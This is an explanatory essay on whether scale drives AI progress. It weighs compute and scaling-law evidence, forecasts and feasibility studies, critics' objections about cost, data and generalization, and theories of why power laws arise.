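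By September the emphasis had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at building the next generation of AI. If those systems speed up progress by finding better methods, much of the recent acceleration comes from methods rather than scale. A supporter of the scaling view can reply that scale produced those systems. Amodei sees internal results that outsiders can't check, but also has a large financial interest in investors believing in scaling.

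### The argument step by step

The case has four steps, and critics can reject any one of them while accepting the others.

| Step | Main support | What critics dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls predictably as compute grows | Trends over many orders of magnitude; forecasts such as the one for GPT-4 | Why the curves exist, how far they extend, and whether they hold in domains such as robotics |
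| Falling loss has brought new abilities | In-context learning in GPT-3; the better results of later models | Whether a lower loss means a more capable model |
| Developers can buy more compute | Rapid growth in training compute since 2020 | Whether power, chips, data or money will run out |
| Developers can therefore forecast progress and pay for it | The record of forecasts based on compute | How much of the progress came from better methods |

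One objection is that power laws have severe diminishing returns. Supporters reply that compute has been growing by a multiple each year, and as long as it keeps growing by the same factor, the reducible loss falls by the same percentage every year. At the exponent of 0.178 that Pearce and Song calculated, fivefold annual growth in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 25% a year, while growth of 2.5 times a year would cut it by about 15%. Progress would therefore slow if compute grew more slowly, even if the power law still held.

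The link between loss and ability is harder to quantify because the successive models that OpenAI and other supporters cite differed in more than their loss.

The conclusion also depends on what one wants to forecast. If methods improve at a steady rate, a trend in compute can predict progress fairly well even if compute causes only half of it, but the forecast would fail if that improvement sped up or stalled. A developer deciding whether to spend the next billion on chips or on researchers also needs to know how much of the progress compute causes.

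### What a predictable curve lets a developer do

Extrapolating from small models lets researchers test new ideas with much less compute. If each test uses a thousandth of the final run's compute, a hundred tests use a tenth of it. Researchers can reject most ideas at small scale and put only those that improve the scaling curve into the large model. This method works only if improvements at small scale hold at large scale, so the choices that misled Kaplan and colleagues matter in practice.

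A reliable curve also lets a developer commit money early, which projects of this size require. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At its recent growth rate, training compute increases almost thirtyfold in that time. A developer therefore has to order the building, chips and electricity for a model far larger than any it has trained. Evidence such as OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss makes such an order seem less risky.

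Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI under agreements that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceXAI agreements alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so the company is counting on rapid growth.

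A company can forecast a model's loss without knowing how much customers will pay, or when. Even if it is almost certain that a larger model will be better, it can go bankrupt by buying the chips a year too early. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei buys compute more cautiously than some competitors because even a slight miscalculation could ruin his company.

### One recipe in many domains

Supporters also point out that scaling follows power laws in many domains besides text. These include speech recognition, as well as images, video and mathematics, where nearly the same transformer was used. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extended the pattern to code. Because some of this data is written by people and some is recorded by cameras and microphones, the pattern is hard to attribute to a peculiarity of language. Supporters argue that the simplest explanation is that it comes from how neural networks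 learn.

This gives supporters a reason to expect scaling to work in new fields before anyone has tried it. A field that seems to need its own theory may only need a large dataset, a suitable objective and enough compute. Amodei's 2017 document was already general rather than specifically about language models, and he mentions robotics and game-playing programs such as AlphaGo as part of its background.

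The argument offers strong evidence that scaling is not specific to language, but weaker evidence about how much scale will help in a new field. The exponents differ widely between domains, so the same increase in data improves performance far more in some than in others. The successful domains also had plenty of data that people had already recorded for other purposes. Robotics lacks such data, so results there are a separate test of scaling.

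### Forecasts based on compute

If compute drives progress, one can forecast AI by estimating how much compute an ability needs and when someone will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra used this method in a 2020 report on "biological anchors" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution.

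Cotra estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person's learning from birth to adulthood takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the low anchor for the compute needed to train transformative AI. The high anchor, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is the total computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution. The anchors in between are estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's capacity, with the amount of training data calculated from scaling laws. Cotra weighted the anchors, projected the price of compute, developers' spending and improvements in algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. In 2022 Cotra revised the median to about 2040.

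GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the low anchor, and was not transformative. Cotra had given that anchor little weight, so this does not refute the report, but it shows that matching a lifetime of human computation is not enough to make AI transformative. A bigger problem is that the anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast date depends heavily on how one weights them. Cotra also expected the compute available per dollar to double every 2.5 years and the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. Both assumptions made the forecast too late, because chips have improved faster since 2023, with performance per dollar doubling every 1.7 years by Epoch AI's estimate, and most later estimates of algorithmic progress are also faster.

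Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a simpler method in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which was to count orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added about another half. Together these raised "effective compute", the amount of compute that would have been needed to get the same results with the old algorithms. Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", meaning changes that help a model use what it has learned, such as access to tools. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken about four years. Aschenbrenner argued that a similar step after GPT-4 could plausibly produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

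The hardware part of this forecast has held up well so far. Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster of around 2026 to have the power of about a million H100s, the Nvidia chips that were standard in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Aschenbrenner's projection of ten million for around 2028 looks harder to reach, as Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January of that year. The forecast about AI researchers has another year to run, and Amodei's account of recent progress suggests that it may come close. But even if it comes true, it will be poor evidence that compute alone is responsible, because half of the effective compute in the forecast comes from better algorithms, and the gains from unhobbling are counted on top of that.

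### Can scaling continue to 2030?

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), a report by the research institute Epoch AI, examined whether developers could physically keep increasing training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year. That was faster than mobile phone adoption or solar power capacity had grown at their peaks. The report concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. The increase in compute from GPT-4 to such a run would be proportionally about as large as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

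The study estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row applies because some training steps have to happen one after another, so adding chips can't shorten a run indefinitely. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips.

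The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s that drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together used about 20 gigawatts on average in 2024.

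Developers are so far on course. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of key findings is Grok 4, released by xAI in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run has to grow about threefold a year, which is slower than the recent pace. The biggest data centres are also approaching one gigawatt, the low end of what the study expected from a single site by 2030. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, again found that existing trends in compute, data, energy and investment could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

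These studies test whether compute can keep growing. They do not show that the result will be worth the cost, and the 2024 study largely set aside the investment decision.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI updated its main figures in November 2026. The table combines them with two figures from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, one for the record size of data centres and one for company spending.

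| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |

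The first three rows are consistent, because 3.5 times the spending at 1.49 times the performance per dollar gives about 5.2 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending supplies about three-quarters of that growth and cheaper computation about a quarter. Sutton's argument relies on falling prices instead. The difference is important because researchers can wait for prices to fall, but spending grows only if somebody keeps approving larger budgets. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

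Training compute is also growing faster than the supply of new chips, partly because leading developers have taken a larger share of the world's compute. They can still take more, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of it in 2025. But as Epoch AI points out, once they use most of the supply, their growth will depend on total production. Investment in AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, and further acceleration would require dramatic changes in the economy.

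Training compute has also grown because leading training runs have become longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. If everything else continued at the same pace, training compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

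Developers can also slow down by choice. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay in which Amodei announced the delay. The stated reason is unrelated to disappointing returns from scale.

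## The case that scale is not the main driver, or not for long

Most critics of the scaling view accept that loss falls as compute grows. Some argue that each improvement costs too much for the trend to last, and others that further progress needs ideas or data that developers don't have. Others think text and images were unusually easy cases. These objections are independent, and events in 2026 have weakened some more than others.

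### A million times the compute

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the argument from cost in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), using the same curves that impressed the enthusiasts. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. By Kaplan's law, accuracy then grows as C^0.05. Solving for compute gives

C = k·a²⁰

where a is the accuracy and k is a constant. The compute needed grows as the 20th power of the accuracy, the data as about the 11th power and the parameters as about the 13th. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

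In Ord's view, better methods don't change this, because they lower the constant k but not the exponent. He finds a similar pattern in reasoning models. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart of the model's score on a hard mathematics contest for high-school students. The score rises in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the compute required. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord said that developers had halved the error once, using a million times the compute. A second halving would take another millionfold increase, and a third would probably be out of reach.

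Ord's arithmetic is right for Kaplan's formula, but that formula has no irreducible loss. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's own loss is already within 10% of the irreducible loss, so no amount of compute could halve it. A developer can halve only the reducible part, which takes about 50 times the compute with Pearce and Song's exponent of 0.178, not a million times. Ord also noticed that DeepMind's curve bends away from a straight line and took this as a sign of even worse returns, but irreducible loss produces the same bend.

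Ord's verdict is that AI progress has been impressive per year but not per dollar, and that the scaling laws show "poor but predictable scaling". Ord doesn't conclude that developers were foolish to scale. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, which was possible because the early models had been so cheap. A large company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the benefits might be enormous. Ord's argument is compatible with scale having driven most of the progress so far, but it is a reason to doubt that scale can keep doing so once budgets stop multiplying.

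Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will let developers with little compute nearly catch up with the leaders. If loss falls toward a fixed floor as compute grows, and two developers use equally good methods, the loss of the one with less compute can exceed the other's by at most its own distance from the floor. That limit shrinks as the smaller developer's compute grows, however fast the larger one's grows.

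The usual reply to both arguments is that a small drop in loss can bring a large gain in ability. Accuracy on Ord's measure rose by only 30% between GPT-3.5 and the first OpenAI model to produce major mathematical results, which had a log-perplexity of about 0.76. OpenAI expects small drops to matter more as the loss nears its floor. If so, a follower with only slightly higher loss may be far less capable.

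But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks how much of the link between perplexity and mathematical ability arises because everything about the models was improving over time. The example still shows that the reciprocal of the loss is a poor measure of what a developer gets for its money.

### Small models that overtook large ones

Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere and now runs Adaption Labs, argues that adding compute improves performance less than enthusiasts think because so many other factors affect it. The best-known version of her argument is the 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, but *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) had already given most of the examples.

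| Smaller model | Larger model it outperformed | Size relative to the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Falcon 180B | 4.4% |
| Gemma 27B | Falcon 180B | 15% |
| Command R 35B | Falcon 180B | 19% |
| Aya 23 8B | BLOOM 176B | 4.5% |

To check whether these were isolated cases, Hooker looked at two years of entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Over time, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

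Part of Hooker's explanation is cleaner data, since removing duplicates and poor text lets a model learn as much from less training. Hooker attributes most of the rest to techniques that are applied after pretraining and add little to the training compute, such as training a model to follow instructions, or distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Small-scale experiments support the emphasis on data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) attributes more of the efficiency gains since 2019 to better data than to better model designs.

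The examples are weaker evidence against the scaling view than they appear, because a model with fewer parameters can still be trained with more compute. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Llama-3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon 180B's compute, although it has only about 1/22 of the parameters. BLOOM trained on fewer than 0.4 trillion tokens, so Llama-3 8B used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM did. Much of the table therefore repeats Chinchilla's finding that, for the same compute, a smaller model trained on more data can outperform a larger one. But Llama-3 8B also outperformed Falcon 180B with about a fifth of the compute, which does support Hooker's point.

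A small model's performance can also depend on compute spent on a larger one. If a developer trains a huge model and uses it to write or grade training data for a small one, the small model's own training compute leaves out some of the compute used to produce it. Whether to count the large model's compute in the small model's total is an unsolved measurement problem, according to Epoch AI.

### The "wall" of late 2024

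In November 2024 several news organisations, whose reports are collected in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, reported that the leading developers were gaining less from larger models than they had hoped. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better than earlier models at coding. Bloomberg wrote that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

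Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded, "There is no wall." Amodei conceded that he had only "inductive inference" to support the view that the next two years would be like the previous ten, but he had seen the trend continue often enough to expect it to go on.

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes another account of the missing Claude model, from the industry analysts SemiAnalysis. They reported that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected, and that Anthropic kept it in-house to generate training data and reward signals for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This made commercial sense because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so a Sonnet with most of the ability of an Opus was the better product. Understanding AI thought that both accounts could be true. OpenAI had just begun selling a $200-a-month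 subscription, so developers clearly believed that some customers would pay for the best model. If either company had had a dramatically better one, it would probably have sold it at a high price.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a poor reception. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI probably considered the model worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 followed that summer with less training compute than GPT-4.5, which broke the pattern of ever larger runs. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all of its gains came from reinforcement learning and other post-training.

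Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* recounts that the critic Gary Marcus saw the small improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as textbook diminishing returns. But if SemiAnalysis is right about the base model, GPT-5 did not come from a larger pretraining run, so the small improvement is very little evidence about what larger runs would achieve.

In the perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, as Mowshowitz points out, pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. So the reports of a stall had a real basis. But this doesn't show that the scaling curve had flattened, because for much of that period OpenAI was reusing a base model rather than testing a bigger one. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5.

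Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and then fell fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) maintains that pretraining never stopped improving but had become "boring" next to reinforcement learning, which got most of the attention. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Ord suspects that the chart's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the held-out dataset is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

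Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that AI progress is not hitting a wall. The evaluation group METR studied the company from the inside in 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI systems doing research, so it is not clearly due to scale.

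Some critics have not changed their position. In early 2026 Hooker told The Indian Express, in *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, that "scaling laws are broken now" and that making transformers bigger could no longer bring gains. OpenAI's results since then are hard to reconcile with such a strong claim. Hooker also predicted more narrowly that no developer would quadruple the size of its model in the following year. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish model sizes.

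Marcus, in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, points to Meta, whose latest model was good but not great, and to xAI, which Elon Musk said "was not built right first time around". These are weak tests of scaling because both companies had plenty of compute, and so did the competitors they fell behind. The two cases show that compute is not sufficient, but not that a larger training run by a competent team would bring little improvement.

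### When the text runs out

One explanation for the trouble in 2024 was a shortage of good training text. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) gives the standard estimate that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for repeated training on the same text. If training sets kept growing at their recent pace, developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Doubling Qwen3-8B's training set three times would nearly reach that limit.

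In a 2022 version of this estimate, developers would exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. The newer version gives a later date, partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be about as useful as books and other edited text.

New sources of text are smaller than they seem. The newsletter AI Snake Oil estimated how much text could come from transcribing all of YouTube, which had about 150 billion minutes of video. If every minute contained nonstop speech at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would come to about 30 trillion tokens. But most of the video is music, game footage or other material without usable speech, and the newsletter's estimate was well below the 15 trillion tokens already used to train Llama 3.

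Developers can also use the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues measured what this is worth in a 2023 study, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion tokens, and varied how often each model saw the same data. They then replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

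U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes over them after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. When R is small, each repetition is worth almost as much as new text, but as R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and further repetition adds almost nothing.

| Passes over the data | Worth, in multiples of the original data | Value compared with all-new text |
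|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 38% |
| No limit | 16.4 | – |

Training on the same text four times is therefore nearly as good as having four times as much text, but no amount of repetition is better than having about 16 times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers split it as Chinchilla recommends, the data they need grow about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, four times as much data would meet the growth in demand for less than two years, and 16 times as much for about three and a half. Villalobos and colleagues already allowed for repetition in their figure of 300 trillion, so repetition doesn't increase that figure further. Code is another partial remedy. Muennighoff and colleagues found that it could make up as much as half of the training data without harming results on language tasks.

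The value of synthetic data, which models write themselves, is harder to assess. When reports appeared that scaling had hit a wall, Platformer said that synthetic data had not yet produced a breakthrough. The newsletter behind the YouTube estimate, now called AI as Normal Technology, expected self-generated data to work well in a closed world such as the game of Go and perhaps in programming, but not in open-ended tasks such as translation. The difference is whether something other than the model can check the output, as tests can for a program but not for a translation. The largest gains from reinforcement learning have come where checking is easy, which fits this expectation. But if Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Opus as SemiAnalysis described, a large model's output can also improve a general-purpose assistant.

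The renewed fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is the best evidence that a shortage of text has not stopped progress so far. But OpenAI hasn't published how much text its recent models trained on, how often they repeated it or how much of it was synthetic, so we can't tell from the gains how close the limit is. The period in which Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out has also only just begun.

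### The age of research

Sutskever's objection goes beyond data. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and now another age of research, "just with big computers". He says companies loved scaling because it was a less risky way to spend money than research. But he doesn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

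Sutskever thinks the fundamental problem is that models generalize far worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. Developers build reinforcement learning exercises with benchmarks in mind, so a model can score very well on the benchmarks and still introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first.

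Sutskever accepts Amodei's evolutionary explanation of why people need so little data, but only for sight and movement. Our ancestors had no use for algebra or programming, yet people learn both from very little data. This suggests to him that people have a better way of learning, which researchers could in principle discover. He says he has ideas about what it is but won't discuss them publicly, so nobody can evaluate them yet.

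Sutskever also thinks finding such ideas takes less compute than the industry assumes. AlexNet, the image classifier that began the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. On this account, the transformer's success depended on both the idea and the compute used to validate it, so it makes little sense to credit only one of them.

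Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). LeCun proposes a different kind of model, called JEPA. A language model predicts the next token, while a JEPA model predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out details that don't matter. LeCun wants to use such systems as world models, which predict the results of actions so that a machine can plan before it acts. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command, but for now such planning works only on short, specific tasks.

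LeCun objects to scaling language models rather than to scaling in general. His designs may also need large amounts of video and compute, and if they succeed, people may well call the result another success for scaling.

In The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman replies that the data support continued scaling, and that a language model had recently disproved a conjecture that had long stumped mathematicians. Models can evidently produce new knowledge, so sceptics who thought next-token predictors never would were wrong. This is a weaker answer to Sutskever, though, because developers can set endless exercises in mathematics and check the results. Altman also grants that on very long tasks requiring good judgment, language models "seem much worse than people".

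Transformer concludes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The sceptics rely mostly on what they think intelligence requires. They also have commercial interests, as Amodei and Altman do. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach, and LeCun and Hooker have both founded companies that would benefit if scaling language models proved to be a dead end.

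### Were text and images special?

People who accept that scaling worked in language may still doubt that it will work in other domains. Ord and Sutskever both give reasons why text suited scaling so well. Almost any challenge for an AI system can be put in writing, as Alan Turing noted in the mid-20th century, so a model that predicts text well has to handle an enormous range of subjects. Sutskever describes pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". This data was plentiful, and developers didn't have to decide which skills to teach because they could use all of it.

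These advantages amount to three conditions, which one can check in any other domain.

| Condition | How text met it | What to ask elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Data are plentiful and free | People had already written trillions of words for their own reasons | Do the recordings exist, or does somebody have to pay for each one? |
| Data are varied | The same collection contains recipes, proofs, court rulings and gossip | Does each new task or setting need its own data? |
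| The loss is close to the goal | Predicting what an expert will write takes some of the expert's knowledge | Can the loss fall a long way without the model getting better at the task? |

Photographs from the web met the first two conditions in much the same way. The third is hardly an issue in image classification, because the error that researchers plot is what they want to reduce.

A domain can fail one of these tests and still have a power law. In Hestness and colleagues' speech experiments, for example, the training audio needed expensive transcripts, but the error still fell along a power law. When data are costly, as they are in robotics, the curve may be regular, but nobody can afford enough data to follow it very far. If the data lack variety, the curve may describe progress only in the settings where researchers collected them. And if the loss poorly measures the goal, a developer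 can lower it for years and make little progress toward that goal.

Developers can sometimes create the missing conditions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems rewards correct answers, which is very close to the goal, and it generates its own data, but it lacks variety. Sutskever has heard that all the companies have teams producing new training environments, which pretraining on text never required. If these environments add enough variety, developers can create the conditions with money and effort. The third group of critics will have been largely right if a model gets better only at the tasks for which someone has built an environment.

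### Better for whom

Variety also matters for the test data. In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio argue that a scaling curve describes performance for the people whose data and judgments went into the evaluation, and may not hold for others. Larger training sets include more communities, and more widely used systems serve more kinds of people. These groups may disagree about what a good output is, so a metric that one group chose can improve steadily while the system gets no better, or gets worse, for another.

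An average can easily hide this. Suppose nine-tenths of a test set comes from one group and one-tenth from another, and both start with the same error. If the error falls by 10% for the large group and rises by 10% for the small one, the average still falls by 8%.

OpenAI's perplexity figures are a narrow case of the same problem, because the company measured them on its own code. OpenAI warns that GPT-2's and GPT-3's ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what those models trained on. One remedy is to fit a separate scaling law for each domain. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the AI company Magic, does this for 167 domains, including software engineering, law and local news, so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another.

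There is some evidence against the objection for text prediction. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other collections that differed from the training data. The loss was higher on these collections, but as the models grew it fell almost in parallel with the loss on text like the training data. This result is about predicting different kinds of English writing. It does not show the same for questions of judgment, such as whether a comment is offensive or a summary is fair, where two groups can want opposite answers from the same model.

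## Why power laws appear, and whether to expect them everywhere

If power laws come from something general about how neural networks learn, they should recur wherever people train large networks. But if they come from a peculiarity of text, other kinds of data may have a much smaller exponent or no power law at all. Theorists have proposed several explanations and disagree about both what sets the exponent and where power laws should appear.

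### Geometry

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. Photographs of one chair may have a million pixels each, but if they differ only in the camera's height, direction and distance and in the brightness of the room, they vary in four ways. They therefore lie on a four-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible images. The dimension of this surface, d, is called the data's intrinsic dimension.

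In this theory, a network divides the surface into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each one. Suppose the surface is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the network cuts it into smaller cubes with sides of length s. There are s^(−d) small cubes, so if each takes a fixed number of parameters, N is proportional to s^(−d). Many networks approximate a smooth function with flat pieces, and the gap between a flat piece and a smooth curve shrinks as s². The reducible loss is roughly proportional to the square of that gap, or s⁴. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d), this gives

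L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

and the exponent is 4/d.

Halving the side length of the cubes cuts the reducible loss to one-sixteenth regardless of the dimension d, but it multiplies the number of cubes by 2^d.

| | d = 4 | d = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, 4/d | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fall in reducible loss from 10× the parameters | 90% | 21% |
| Parameters needed to halve it | 2× | about 1,000× |
| Parameters needed to cut it to one-sixteenth | 16× | about 1 trillion× |

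This would also explain why some power laws last for so many orders of magnitude. In 40 dimensions, making the cubes even modestly smaller takes an enormous increase in network size, so a developer can scale up for a long time before the network has resolved the surface.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, apply the same reasoning to data. With D training examples scattered over the surface, the distance from a new example to its nearest neighbour shrinks as D^(−1/d), which again leads to an exponent of about 4/d. They also describe a regime in which a small model has far more data than it needs. The gap between its loss and the best loss it could reach then shrinks as 1/D, regardless of the data. Developers rarely train large models in that regime, so the exponents they measure should depend on the data.

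The theory does well on artificial problems. Sharma and Kaplan used a "teacher" network with between 2 and 19 inputs to generate data, then trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate it. They estimated the intrinsic dimension separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer, and their estimate was close to 4 divided by the exponent. When they added the outputs of a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher, the harder six-input part alone set the exponent, as the theory predicts.

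Real data fit the theory less well. Sharma and Kaplan found good agreement for simple classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but Bahri and colleagues found the relation less clear on standard image datasets. For language, Kaplan's size exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, while the measured dimension of a GPT-2 model's internal activity was above 90. Sharma and Kaplan point out that 4/d is only a minimum for the exponent, because a network can exploit simple structure in the data and improve faster. But the theory concerns the reducible loss, and the refitted Chinchilla exponent for that is 0.348, which implies a dimension of only about 11. This exponent is consistent with the minimum but about eight times as large, so the measured dimension is almost useless for predicting it.

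In Bahri and colleagues' image experiments, adding noise to the pictures changed the data exponent considerably, while merging CIFAR-100's 100 classes into fewer, broader ones had no visible effect. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the inputs than on the task. If that holds in other domains, developers can't make a domain scale faster just by choosing coarser labels.

### Skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, and that a network learns the most frequently used pieces first. One piece might be how to close a bracket, and another how to continue a list of dates.

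Suppose the k-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−s), and that lacking a skill costs the same amount of loss each time the model needs it. After the model has learned n skills, the reducible loss is the total frequency of all the others:

L − E ∝ Σ k^(−s), summed over k > n, ≈ n^(1−s)/(s − 1)

If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss follows a power law with exponent s − 1. With s = 1.1, for example, a model ten times larger learns ten times as many skills and has about 21% less reducible loss.

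The result depends on skill frequencies following a power law. If each skill were half as common as the one before, every additional skill would halve the remaining loss, and the curve would fall exponentially. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), which proposes a related theory, notes that Michaud and colleagues assume this power law.

To look for such skills in real language models, Michaud and colleagues grouped a model's predictions automatically, using the gradients that training would apply to its parameters. They tentatively found that the frequencies of the groups roughly follow a power law, with an exponent that matches the measured scaling law. The theory can also explain why some abilities appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. A model may learn each skill all at once, but the loss changes gradually because it averages over thousands of skills.

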